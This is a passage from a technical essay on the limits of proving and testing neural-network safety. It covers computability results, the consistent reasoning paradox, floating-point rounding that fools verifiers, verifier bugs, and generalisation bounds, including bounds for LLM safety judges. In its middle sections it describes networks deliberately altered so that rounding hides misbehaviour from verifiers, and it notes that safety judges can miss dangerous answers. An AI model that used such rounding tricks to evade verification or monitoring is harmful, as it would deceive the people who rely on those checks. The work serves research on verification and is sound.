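They also trained two kinds of network on problems from such classes, with 8,000 examples. For K = 1, one kind had an error of about 0.26 when the inputs were accurate to within 2⁻¹⁰, and the error was no lower at 2⁻³⁰, with inputs a million times more accurate. The other kind's error stayed at 0.30. Both errors are above 0.1, as the theorem requires. The problems were designed to illustrate the theorem, so the experiment does not show how often such problems come up.

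### When an algorithm can find the network

The theorem gives a different class of problems for each K, so it doesn't show that any given task is limited to three digits of accuracy, or to six. A particular task may have no such limit, or one too fine to matter.

Colbrook and colleagues also identify a condition under which an algorithm succeeds. If two very different images produce nearly the same measurements, a method that recovers both has to react violently to small measurement errors, because only a small difference in the measurements separates them. The condition rules this out for the images of interest. For some constant C, any two of them, x and x′, must satisfy

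‖x − x′‖ ≤ C‖A(x − x′)‖

so that images far apart also have measurements far apart. The images of interest are those that a small number of simple patterns, called wavelets, can describe. Most natural images come close to this. For measurements like those in MRI, a suitable random choice of what to measure makes the condition hold with high probability.

When a slightly stronger technical condition holds, an algorithm can build a network called a FIRENET from the matrix A and a few settings, without any training images. The network's error shrinks exponentially with the number of layers, down to a level set by the noise and by how far the image departs from the wavelet description.

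Colbrook and colleagues compared a FIRENET with AUTOMAP, a trained network for MRI. They searched for small disturbances to the measurements that would most damage the image. AUTOMAP's image was completely deformed, while the FIRENET's remained stable under disturbances at least as large. Stability alone is easy to achieve, since a network that always returns a blank image is perfectly stable. Another network, trained on noisy measurements, was stable but almost erased a line of small text that the researchers had added to the image, whereas the FIRENET preserved it.

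This comparison also weakens the link between the theorem and the failures of real networks. AUTOMAP failed on an image that the FIRENET reconstructed from the same kind of measurements, so an algorithm could have found a stable network. AUTOMAP failed because of how people had designed and trained it. *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020), a medical-imaging paper that discusses earlier work by the same researchers, also holds that algorithms can compute such networks under some conditions but not others.

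When the University of Cambridge announced the theorem, it made the much broader claim that AI generally suffers from inherent limitations. Later in the announcement, it reported the researchers' view that not all AI is flawed and that AI is reliable in specific areas, using specific methods, which is closer to what they proved.

In *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) prove a related theorem about classification. For many simple classification problems, training a ReLU network of fixed architecture yields a network that is either inaccurate or unstable, although accurate and stable networks exist. The journal version adds that the network's dimensions must be allowed to vary for it to be stable. The theorem is therefore an argument against fixing a network's size in advance, but it does not rule out methods that adapt the size to the problem.

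### Sharp boundaries and the EU's AI Act

Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024), in *A Computability Approach to Legal Requirements of the EU AI Act*, use the same theory to ask whether digital computers can meet legal demands such as transparency. They treat computability as a precondition for trustworthiness. By this standard, an algorithm must approximate the right answer to any desired accuracy, with a known bound on the error. A problem can fail this test because no algorithm solves it, or because a solution exists but no learning algorithm finds it from data.

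Their first theorem is that no algorithm can classify inputs correctly if two of the classes touch. For example, SMIRK, the open braking system, uses its pedestrian detector when the time to collision is under four seconds. If the exact time is a real number that may equal four, no algorithm can always distinguish four seconds from slightly less.

As stated, the theorem is too broad. The numbers between 0 and 1 and those between 1 and 2 form two classes with no gap, but if 1 is never an input, an algorithm can determine the class by refining its approximation of the input until it is clearly above or below 1. The theorem requires an input exactly on the boundary. Even then, engineers can avoid the problem by accepting either answer in a narrow band. If both answers are acceptable between 3.99 and 4.01 seconds, a single approximation accurate to 0.01 seconds is enough.

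The second theorem concerns learning. Boche and colleagues state that for every learning algorithm and every error ε, there is a network whose weights the algorithm cannot recover to within ε, whatever data the network supplies. Weights that compute exactly the same function also count as correct. The difficulty comes from functions such as

f(x) = k·[ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1/k²) + ReLU(x − 2/k²)],

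a triangular bump with height 1/k and slope k. As k grows, the bump flattens towards zero, but the weights needed to produce its slope grow without limit. Data from this network look almost like data from a network that always outputs zero.

A learner that returned the zero network would therefore get every output nearly right but fail the theorem's test, because its weights are far from the correct ones. A corollary shows that no algorithm can recover the exact function of every network. Neither result prevents an algorithm from learning a close approximation, which is what developers usually want.

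(The lemma behind the second theorem also needs repair. It assumes only that the data of two series of problems get closer together, while their solutions stay apart. But an algorithm can easily return 0 for every whole number k from 2 upwards and 1 for every k + 1/k, although these inputs also get arbitrarily close. The argument works if both series approach the same limit, as they do for the bumps and for the treatment rates.)

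Boche and colleagues find that the obstacles disappear when all values are whole numbers within fixed limits, as they are after developers quantise both the weights and the data. Any classification of finitely many inputs is computable, because a program can store the answers in a table, although for SMIRK's camera images the table would be impossibly large. An algorithm can also recover any network with whole-number weights, but their proof encodes all the weights in the digits of a single training example, so whoever prepares the example must already know the network.

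They warn that quantisation brings a new problem, because no algorithm can decide for every input whether rounding has changed the answer by less than ε. This is less serious than it sounds, because a general bound on the error can be easy to prove even when it is impossible to decide exactly for each input. The problem arises even for f(x) = x, since an algorithm cannot decide whether a number lies exactly ε from the nearest whole number, but rounding to a whole number never changes x by more than one half.

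Boche and colleagues conclude that legal requirements such as transparency and a right to explanation may be impossible to satisfy on digital hardware when a decision concerns a continuous physical process. They add that the result depends on how people describe the task, and they call their notion of trustworthiness rather strict. These qualifications matter because the impossibility affects a rule that demands the exact answer at a sharp boundary, and regulators can write rules with tolerances instead.

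### The consistent reasoning paradox

A question about the two treatments might state a rate as ½, or describe the same rate with a program that prints ever better approximations to ½. In a preprint, Bastounis and colleagues call a system a *consistent reasoner* if it answers correctly however a question describes the problem. Their consistent reasoning paradox is that, for some collections of problems, an AI exists that is always right when each problem has only one wording, but any AI that answers every wording is wrong infinitely often.

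The treatment problem shows why. Only one problem in the collection has more than one right answer, the one where the rates are equal. If each problem has only one wording, a programmer can store an answer to the tied problem and let the program compare the rates in all other cases. If every wording is allowed, infinitely many sentences describe the tie, and no algorithm can recognise them all.

Anyone with the AI's code can write a question that the AI cannot answer correctly. The question defines both rates by programs that simulate the AI on this same question. Both programs print 1 while the simulated AI is still working. Once it recommends a plan, they make the treatment that the plan favours less work very slightly faster, so if the AI answers, its plan is wrong. The question contains the AI's code and is at most 3,300 characters longer than that code in the programming language MATLAB.

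The paradox also applies to checking for errors. To judge whether the plan (1, 0) is right, a checker has to distinguish a tie from a tiny advantage for the second treatment. Knowing that (0, 1) is right doesn't settle this, because in a tie both plans are right. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no checker is always correct, and that no randomised checker is right with probability above one half on every input. They also prove that some correct answers have no proof that any AI could give as an explanation.

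Bastounis and colleagues conclude that any artificial general intelligence will make such errors if it always answers. This conclusion reaches further than the theorem does in practice:

- The equivalent sentences that cause trouble contain programs. If a doctor writes the rates as ordinary fractions, comparing them takes one step in any wording.
- A language model with hundreds of billions of weights cannot read a question that contains them all. Bastounis and colleagues reply that only the code for arithmetic is needed, but a language model has no separate part for arithmetic. They also argue that a true general intelligence must accept questions of any length, since a person with a scrollbar could find the last digit of an arbitrarily long number. Finding a last digit is far easier than answering every question about programs, which people cannot do either.
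- The limit of one half applies to the worst input. A checker can still be right 95% of the time on the questions that people actually ask.

They also show chatbots from 2024 solving one treatment problem and failing another. These failures don't demonstrate the paradox, because chatbots also make ordinary mistakes and the questions were not built from the chatbots' code.

### Systems that can say "I don't know"

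Bastounis and colleagues prove that a system that may decline to answer can handle every wording of a problem without ever being wrong. The system is given a question and a time limit. In the treatment example, it compares increasingly accurate approximations of the rates. If these show that the rates differ before time runs out, it answers "I know", gives the plan and proves it correct from the digits it has read. Otherwise it answers "I don't know". With enough time, it solves every problem that has a single right answer, but it never solves a tie.

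The time limit is necessary because no algorithm can tell in advance, for every question, whether more time would help. Stopping too early can leave a question unanswered but never produces a wrong answer. Boche and colleagues are more pessimistic about whether a machine can detect when it needs help, because they require it to recognise exactly the cases in which it fails. A system avoids this requirement if it is allowed to request help unnecessarily. In their own example, a smooth function approximates one that jumps at zero, and an algorithm can confirm that the approximation is accurate away from the jump.

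Declining to answer works when a person or another system can take over. Until then, an automated system still has to do something, and a car that answers "I don't know" must either brake or drive on. SMIRK's check for unfamiliar images is a rough, unproven form of "I don't know", and its designers chose driving on as the default.

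## Errors between the proof and the running software

A proof about a neural network usually describes a mathematical function of real numbers. A car runs a program, on a chip that rounds nearly every result. The proof and the program can come apart in several places:

- **Rounding:** Computers keep a fixed number of digits, so most results are slightly off.
- **Order of operations:** With rounding, the result of a sum depends on the order in which the program adds the terms.
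- **Compilers and libraries:** Some compiler settings allow the compiler to reorder calculations for speed, and two libraries can return slightly different values for the same exponential.
- **Processor faults:** In 1994, users discovered that Intel's Pentium chip got some divisions wrong. Stray radiation can also flip a bit in memory, and one flipped bit can turn a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.
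- **Programming errors:** The program may not do what its description says.
- **Verifier errors:** A bug in the verifier can make its verdict wrong.

### Two sums

*Floating-point arithmetic*, the rounded arithmetic that computers use in place of real numbers, works like scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. The common single-precision format takes 32 bits and keeps 24 binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, which is 16,777,216, but just above that only the even ones. Take the sum

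2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

and work from left to right. The first step should give 16,777,217, which the format cannot represent. The computer rounds it to 16,777,216, and subtracting 2²⁴ leaves 0. In the order

2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1

the large numbers cancel first and the result is 1. Double precision, with 64 bits, gives 1 both times, but the same problem returns there at 2⁵³.

Each unit in a neural network adds up many products, often hundreds or thousands. A graphics processor splits this sum among many small processors. The order of the additions can depend on the chip, the library and the number of inputs the program handles at once, and can even vary from run to run.

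A classifier picks the class with the highest score. If the score for "pedestrian" is 0.0000001 higher than the score for "background" in exact arithmetic, a rounding error of 0.0000002 in the wrong direction reverses the answer. An error of that size doesn't change the answer when one score is much higher than the others.

If two tokens in a language model have almost equal scores, a different order of additions can likewise change which one the model prints, and all the later text builds on that token. A service that processes many users' requests together can therefore answer the same prompt differently at different times, even with random sampling switched off. The argument that a language model is a finite automaton assumes that the same window contents always lead to the same token, so it does not cover such a service as it stands.

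### Approved images that the network misclassifies

Jia and Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) that rounding can make a verifier's approval false. They trained two image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for small colour photographs, and used MIPVerify, a verifier that is complete in theory. An approval meant that no small change to the pixels of a given image could change the class the classifier assigned to it.

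Jia and Rinard took 32 images that the verifier had approved for each of two classifiers and darkened them until they only just passed. They then looked for a permitted change to each image that made the running network give a different class. PyTorch, a widely used library, offers several ways to compute the same network, and they tried five, for a total of 320 cases. They found a misclassified image in 82 cases, with at least one from each method. One method, which is faster but makes larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

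The darkened images were extreme borderline cases, but such cases always exist. If an input changes gradually from one the network classifies robustly to one it puts in another class, the margin of safety goes continuously from positive to negative, passing arbitrarily close to zero. An ordinary user would rarely meet such an input, but an attacker can search for one.

Incomplete verifiers do better here because their bounds are loose. CROWN, the bound-propagation method, approved 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the darkened ones, because the slack in its bounds was larger than the rounding error. Jia and Rinard then built a different network for which CROWN also gave a false approval, so loose bounds give no guarantee when someone else supplies the network.

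Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested how far slack can be trusted. This is a single-author preprint written with extensive help from generative AI, but the proof assistant Rocq has checked its theorems. Murray examined a verifier that calculates with exact fractions and whose own code has a machine-checked proof. The verifier uses a number L, called a Lipschitz constant, that limits how fast the gap between two scores can shrink as the input changes. It approves an image against all changes of total size ε if, for every competing class,

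gap > L·ε.

L is usually an overestimate, which gives the verifier a margin for error. Murray still found false approvals for all three single-precision image classifiers tested, but only for changes of between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. The search found none for ordinary test images at the usual values of ε, from 0.141 to 0.3.

Murray then altered the networks so that large numbers cancelled in exact arithmetic but left rounding errors behind. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the verifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, at least 24 of them falsely. For the other two classifiers, at least 2.5% and 7.9% of approvals were false. The verifier could not distinguish the altered networks from harmless ones because the two behave almost identically in exact arithmetic.

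### Networks that behave differently on different machines

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish two meanings of soundness in *No Soundness in the Real World*. A verifier is theoretically sound if its approvals are correct for the network as a function on real numbers, and practically sound if they are correct for the network as deployed.

The two sums show how a verifier can have the first property without the second. Many verifiers use interval arithmetic, rounding lower limits down and upper limits up so that the exact result always lies between them. If a single-precision verifier computes 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 in that order, its interval contains only 1. This is the exact sum, but a program that adds in the other order outputs 0. If the verifier follows the program's order, its interval runs from 0 to 2 and contains both results. A double-precision verifier gets exactly 1 in either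 order, so it misses the single-precision result of 0.

To test whether this matters in practice, Szász and colleagues added a component based on such sums to a classifier of handwritten digits. The component left the answers unchanged under some conditions and made nearly all of them wrong under others. In two versions, the effect depended on numerical precision, and the classifier got 98.11% of test images right in one format and 0.11% in the other.

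Three more versions behaved differently depending on the order in which numbers were added. Szász and colleagues ran them in eight environments, covering every combination of two software libraries, an ordinary or a graphics processor, and batches of one or ten images. The first version failed in five environments, the second in one and the third in none. With PyTorch on the graphics processor, the first version classified 0.11% of images correctly in batches of one and 98.11% in batches of ten.

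They then tested the networks with eight verifiers in a total of ten configurations. Three of the verifiers were versions or close relatives of the CROWN approach. All ten configurations exposed the first order-based network, and four exposed the second. None exposed the third or the version that reacted to precision.

Some of these failures are more serious than others. The third order-based network never misbehaved in the eight environments, so missing it is an error only if a verifier must cover every possible order. The precision-based networks did misbehave, and single precision is the default in the main machine-learning libraries. All of these networks were sabotaged, so the experiment does not show how often an honest developer's network would fail in this way. The results matter most to a company that relies on a verifier's approval when accepting a network from outside.

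Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the deployed network's arithmetic is inexact. If the order of additions is fixed and known, a verifier can follow it and be practically sound. If the order can vary, the verifier must find the order that gives the worst result. Szász and colleagues prove that sorting the terms by size does not always find it, and they suspect the general problem is NP-hard.

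### Verifying the code itself

Another approach is to verify the program instead of the mathematical function. Software verifiers already do this for ordinary C code, and they can model floating-point numbers bit by bit. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested how well these verifiers handle neural networks.

One of their examples is SoftSign, the function x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of ReLU. Mathematically, it never decreases as x grows. In single precision, however, it gives 0.9375 for x = 15 but about 0.93749994 for x = 15.00000286. Adding 1 to 15.00000286 gives a denominator just above 16, where representable numbers are twice as far apart as they are just below 16. The computer rounds the denominator up, which makes the fraction too small. A proof that relies on SoftSign never decreasing therefore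 does not hold for the program.

Manino and colleagues assembled 912 pieces of C code, from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Each came with a property to verify and a known answer. The property held for 450 pieces and failed for 462. For some networks taken from the neural-network competition, the answer "safe" relies on verifiers that assume real numbers. Eight software verifiers had 15 minutes of processor time per piece. On average, they gave the right verdict for 11% of the pieces and a wrong one for 3%.

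| Verifier | Right | False alarms | False approvals | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

Most of the wrong verdicts were false alarms, which waste an engineer's time but do not approve a faulty program. Only PeSCo approved code that violated its property. Size was the main obstacle. The average verifier solved 42% of the questions about single layers, but only 3% of those about networks trained to control simple machines, and none about a set of networks that predict how physical systems move. These networks have at most a few hundred units, whereas verifiers that assume real-number arithmetic handle some networks with millions of parameters.

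Libraries can also cause wrong verdicts, because the C standard leaves the exact results of functions such as the exponential partly to whoever writes the library. A verifier therefore has to rely on assumptions about what the program will compute. Manino and colleagues supplied the code of one such library along with the programs. This removed nearly all of CBMC's and Pinaka's wrong verdicts on the affected programs, but most of the verdicts from CPAChecker and PeSCo were then wrong.

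Errors in converting between number formats have caused accidents. Manino and colleagues mention the $370 million Ariane 5 rocket that broke up in 1996. Its software converted a number to a 16-bit format too small to hold it. The same code had worked on Ariane 4, whose flight path never produced so large a value.

### Bugs in verifiers

A verifier may contain programming errors even if its method has been proved sound. *DelBugV* (2023), which presents a tool for tracking down such errors, describes how to settle a disagreement between two verifiers. One of them must have returned a counterexample, so an engineer can run the network on it. If the output violates the specification, the verifier that found no violation is wrong. Otherwise, the verifier that returned the counterexample is wrong. This check can't detect an error if both verifiers give the same wrong answer.

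Rounding complicates even this test, because a counterexample very close to the limit may be valid on one machine and invalid on another. Earlier editions of the annual verification competition accepted counterexamples that broke the limits by a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same question could both count as correct, as Ladner and colleagues explain. In 2026 the organisers ran every counterexample in one fixed version of one library and allowed no tolerance on its inputs. If the output missed the limit by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earned its points, but the organisers did not penalise tools that had approved the network. This makes the results repeatable, though they still depend on the chosen library. Eight of the thirteen tools still gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

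Another way to find bugs is to test verifiers on questions with known answers, like the competition's questions built from 3-SAT formulas. *SoundnessBench* (2024) contains 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples, which the usual search methods are unlikely to find. It exposed bugs in the well-known verifiers Marabou, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the α,β-CROWN team proposed a set of such questions for the 2025 competition. Every question in the set has a counterexample, so a verifier that reports a proof for one of them probably has a bug.

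Bugs in a verifier can survive for years without test programs whose correct verdicts are known. Manino and colleagues, who help develop ESBMC, ran its past versions on their 912 pieces of code. The versions from 2022 and 2023 approved far more programs than earlier ones, but an error in one of ESBMC's algorithms made many of those approvals wrong. Nobody noticed the error until the group released the first edition of its benchmark. The number of wrong verdicts then fell from 295 to zero. It rose to ten in 2025, when ESBMC solved 231 pieces correctly, and returned to zero in 2026, when it solved only 114.

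### Remedies and what they leave to trust

Jia and Rinard warn that a small safety margin, such as verifying a network for changes of up to 0.1 but claiming the result only up to 0.09999, guarantees nothing, because nobody has shown that the rounding error is smaller than the margin. In Murray's altered networks, the rounding error was much larger.

A sound margin needs a proven bound on rounding. Murray replaces the check above with

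gap > L·ε + E,

where E limits how far rounding can move the gap, both for the image itself and for every input within ε of it. The new check rejected every false approval that Murray had found. It also rejects some images that are in fact safe. On the digit classifier, the share of approved test images fell only from 95.7% to 95.5%, and on four other networks the loss was at most about six percentage points. On a classifier of small colour photographs, the share fell from 46.1% to 18.9%. Murray raised it to 33.0% by also running the network in double precision and measuring part of the rounding error directly.

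In double precision, the new check did not reduce the number of images approved, but in a 16-bit format it approved none. This is a serious limitation, since specialised AI chips often use 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers.

Murray's guarantee still depends on code and assumptions that Rocq has not checked. About 2,000 lines of Python carry out the check, and the proofs assume standard rounding and some textbook facts about matrices. TensorFlow, another widely used library, departs from the standard in single precision by replacing the tiniest numbers with zero, so Murray ran the networks without it. Anyone who deploys the networks through other software has to establish that the assumptions hold there too.

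Integer arithmetic avoids rounding in sums. In 32-bit integers, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1 in any order. Jia and Rinard describe a related method for networks that run in floating point. If every weight and every value passed between layers is a multiple of some fixed step, the exact result of each sum is a multiple of a known number, say 0.001. As long as the rounding error stays below 0.0005, the program can recover the exact result by rounding to the nearest multiple. Engineers still have to prove that the error stays below this limit or, with integers, that no sum exceeds the largest number the format can hold. The verifier must also check the converted network, because converting the weights to coarse steps changes the function. Exact verification of such networks is still NP-complete.

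Bugs in verifiers need a different remedy. The verifier can write out a proof that a much smaller program checks. The competition already asks for evidence when a tool claims a counterexample, and Ladner and colleagues name proofs that a network meets its specification as a longer-term goal. With such a proof, people have to trust only the checker and the translation of the network and its specification into the statement being proved. If that statement is about real numbers, even a flawless proof does not cover rounding. The verifier that Murray misled, for example, had a machine-checked proof of its own code.

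All these proofs assume that the chip carries out each instruction correctly, so they do not cover processor faults. Engineers reduce the risk with memory that corrects flipped bits, or by running a calculation on two chips and comparing the results. The comparison will not catch an error caused by a design flaw in both chips, because both will produce the same wrong answer.

### Correct code for the wrong rule

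All of these remedies compare a program with a rule. If the rule is wrong, a program that follows it exactly passes the comparison.

Suppose an engineer defines time to collision as the distance to the pedestrian divided by the car's speed, forgetting that the pedestrian may be moving. If the car is travelling at 10 metres per second and the pedestrian is 45 metres ahead, this formula gives 4.5 seconds, so a system that reacts below four seconds, as SMIRK does, takes no action. But if the pedestrian is running towards the car at 3 metres per second, they will meet in about 3.5 seconds. The car will react too late even if a verifier has proved that the code divides distance by speed correctly for every input, with a sound bound on rounding error.

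Manino and colleagues point out a mistake of this kind in a classic proof that verifying neural networks is as hard as 3-SAT. The proof needs a condition that holds only when an input x is close to 0 or 1, and it uses

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) ≤ ε

for a small number ε. At x = ½ both terms are zero, so the condition holds there as well, and in fact it holds for every x from 0 to 1. A program could evaluate this formula without any error and still accept every fraction that the condition was meant to exclude. (The gadget described earlier repairs the proof.)

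Computing with more digits reduces rounding errors but doesn't correct a wrong rule. To find that mistake, someone has to compare the code with something other than the rule it implements. For time to collision, they could use a simulator that moves both the car and the pedestrian and records when they meet. Even then, the error shows up only if at least one simulated pedestrian is moving.

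## What a finite number of examples or tests can establish

A simulator can expose a wrong rule only in the situations someone simulates, and a network learns only from the examples someone supplies. Even if engineers draw their examples and tests at random from the situations the system will meet in use, they need assumptions to conclude anything about situations they haven't seen. They also need a very large number of tests to show that failures are very rare.

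### Three inputs and eight possible rules

A braking rule might have three yes/no inputs: whether radar reports an object ahead, whether the camera shows a person, and whether the time to collision is under four seconds. These inputs have eight possible combinations. Suppose engineers know the right answer for five combinations, and it is always "don't brake". The remaining three include the one where every input is "yes". Each of the three could call for braking or not, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules fit the five known answers. One of these rules never brakes, and another brakes only when all three inputs are "yes".

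For each unseen combination, four of the eight rules call for braking and four don't, so any answer a learning algorithm gives is right under half of the rules. Averaged over all eight rules, any learning algorithm, including a neural network, is therefore 50% accurate on the unseen combinations, the same as a coin toss.

David Wolpert proved a general version of this in the 1990s, known as the *no-free-lunch theorem*. If every possible rule counts equally, all learning algorithms have the same average accuracy on unseen cases, at least for the usual ways of counting errors. Trying several algorithms and keeping the one that works best on the data does not help, because a scientist who does this is also following a learning algorithm, as Wolpert points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020).

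Treating every rule as equally likely is unrealistic, because most possible rules have no pattern. Wolpert's analysis also covers the case in which some rules are more likely than others. An algorithm then does well to the extent that it favours the kinds of rule that actually occur, but the examples alone cannot establish which kinds those are.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) that the theorem is about algorithms that use only data. Most algorithms also use a *model*, here meaning a set of candidate rules that people choose in advance. Theory can show that such an algorithm does well relative to its model. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) adds that no model has a justification that holds whatever the world is like.

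### What an assumption buys

Suppose engineers fix a list of K candidate rules before they see any data. They then draw m examples fairly and keep a rule that gets all of them right. A rule that is wrong in more than a share ε of situations gets all m examples right with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). The probability that at least one such bad rule passes is therefore less than K·e^(−εm). Setting this to 5% and solving for m gives

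m = (ln K + 3)/ε,

where 3 is the rounded value of ln 20. With that many examples, engineers can be 95% confident that the rule they keep is wrong in at most a share ε of situations. Such a rule is *probably approximately correct*, or PAC, a term from Leslie Valiant's work of the 1980s. For an error of at most 1%, the formula gives:

| Candidate rules | K | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| One rule, fixed in advance | 1 | 300 |
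| Any "and" of some of 30 yes/no inputs or their opposites | 3³⁰ | 3,600 |
| Any setting of 7.5 million parameters with 32 bits each | 2^240,000,000 | 16.6 billion |
| Any rule on 30 yes/no inputs | 2^(2³⁰) | 74 billion |

The last row is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem. Thirty yes/no inputs have only about a billion combinations, far fewer than the number of examples the formula requires. An engineer who assumes nothing about the rule has to see nearly every combination. Assuming the rule is a simple "and" reduces the requirement to 3,600 examples.

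The guarantee holds even if the true rule isn't on the list. In that case, probably no rule on a short list will fit all the examples, and the engineers will notice that their assumption was wrong. They can also keep a rule that makes some mistakes. Its error rate in use is then, with 95% confidence, at most its error rate on the examples plus

√((ln K + 3)/(2m)).

### Why the bounds are often empty for large networks

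The network in the table has as many parameters as the pedestrian detector in SMIRK, the open braking system. With 200,000 training examples, the square root comes to about 20, so the bound guarantees only that the detector's error rate in use is at most 2,000 percentage points above its training error. Researchers call such a bound *vacuous* because it permits any error rate.

A network with a vacuous bound can still perform well. SMIRK's detector missed about 3% of nearby pedestrians on held-out test images. The bound is vacuous because it allows for every possible setting of the parameters, including those that memorise the training images and fail on everything else.

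Engineers can improve the bound by treating the candidates unequally. Before seeing the data, they fix a way to write each rule as a string of bits, such as a compressed file. They then replace ln K with 0.69 times the length in bits of the chosen rule's description. A network that compresses to a small file gets a tight bound, even if it has billions of parameters. The bound holds whether or not the world is simple, but only a few rules can have short descriptions, and if none of those fits the data, the bound is vacuous again.

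### Guarantees for language models

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues used compression to obtain the first useful bounds of this kind for language models trained on large collections of text. They treated each document as one example because the words within a document depend on one another. Since language models can have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, the models had to be compressed into very small files, and the compressed models wrote ungrammatical text.

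Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens instead of documents as examples. One of their datasets has 1.2 trillion tokens. With so many examples, storing each parameter in two to four bits was enough compression to obtain useful bounds, meaning better than guessing every token with equal probability, for models with up to 70 billion parameters that write good text.

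The new bound covers only texts from the training data, not prompts the model has never seen. It limits how badly the model would predict the next token if someone drew that token again after the same text. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the bound is still informative, because many different tokens can follow most texts, and because an estimate of the bounded quantity closely tracked how well models did on other tasks.

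Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the bound by accounting for how much the model's errors vary from token to token. They worked through a typical case with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 20 training tokens per parameter and three bits per parameter. On the training data, such a model gives the right token a geometric mean probability of about 13.5%. The bound guarantees about 2%, compared with 0.002% for random guessing. This guarantee concerns next-token prediction, so a developer can't use it to determine how often a model gives dangerous advice.

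Two papers from 2026 give bounds on something closer to what developers care about. In both, a small change to a finished model is trained, and only the bits needed to describe that change are counted.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model with four billion parameters on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems and database queries. They first trained a "teacher" without limiting the size of the change to the model. They then trained a "student" to imitate it using very few adjustable numbers, each rounded to one of five levels. The student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy. Its guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of its measured accuracy and exceeded the original model's accuracy in all four subject areas.

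In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) studied models that judge whether another model's answer is safe. Their smallest change to an eight-billion-parameter judge takes 80 bits to encode. On BeaverTails, a public collection of 300,567 labelled exchanges, they guaranteed error rates of at most 16.9% to 22.6%, depending on the judge. LoRA, a standard method for making small changes to a model, needed between 0.8 and 28 million bits and gave vacuous bounds.

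In the formula above, with 300,567 examples, an 80-bit change adds only about one percentage point to the error rate on the examples, so the guarantee is weak mainly because the judges make many mistakes. More data would hardly improve it. On the smallest collection, with 792 examples, the same 80 bits add about 19 points.

Both guarantees require that the original model was never trained on the examples used to calculate the bound. Outsiders can rarely check this when the examples are public. The guarantees also stop applying if the conditions of use change. For the judges, giving the model they monitor a new system prompt is enough to void the guarantee.

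### The rule of three

Developers usually get a tighter result by setting some examples aside for a test. According to *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), the best bounds for neural networks are still significantly weaker than estimates from such tests. This is because developers have only one candidate to judge after training, so K = 1 and ln K = 0, however many parameters the system has.

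If a system fails in a share p of situations, it passes n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn) when p is small. This falls to 5% when pn = 3. After n trials without a failure, engineers can therefore be 95% confident that

p ≤ 3/n.

By the statistical *rule of three*, a system that passes 3,000 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate of one in a thousand. At that rate, a billion uses would produce about a million failures. Großmann makes the same point about AI systems in general, that even rare failures add up to a substantial risk at a large enough scale.

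One failure in the n trials raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Engineers who find a failure usually fix it, but the repaired system is a different system and may have a new fault, so strictly they have to start counting trials again.

The rule also assumes that somebody notices every failure. Subtly wrong advice from a language model is harder to notice than a car hitting a dummy. Developers often use another model as the judge, and the judge's overall error rate doesn't show how many failures it misses. If 1% of answers are dangerous, a judge that calls every answer safe is wrong only 1% of the time, well within the guarantees for the judges above. But it misses every dangerous answer, so thousands of trials without a reported failure would be no evidence that the model is safe.

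### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators want failures that could destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in 10⁹ flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing takes 3 × 10⁹ hours without such a failure, or about 342,000 years. Testing ten thousand copies day and night would take 34 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), two NASA researchers, made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also considered a popular solution, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and a vote among the outputs decides the result. If two versions each fail in one hour out of 10⁵, and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 10¹⁰ hours. Engineers can test each version for long enough to confirm the first figure. To confirm independence at this level, they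 would have to measure how often the versions fail together, which takes as long as testing the whole system. In an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, 27 separately written versions of one program failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what a reasonable person should believe after a clean test. If someone begins with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t hours without a failure, the probability of s more clean hours is

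t/(t + s).

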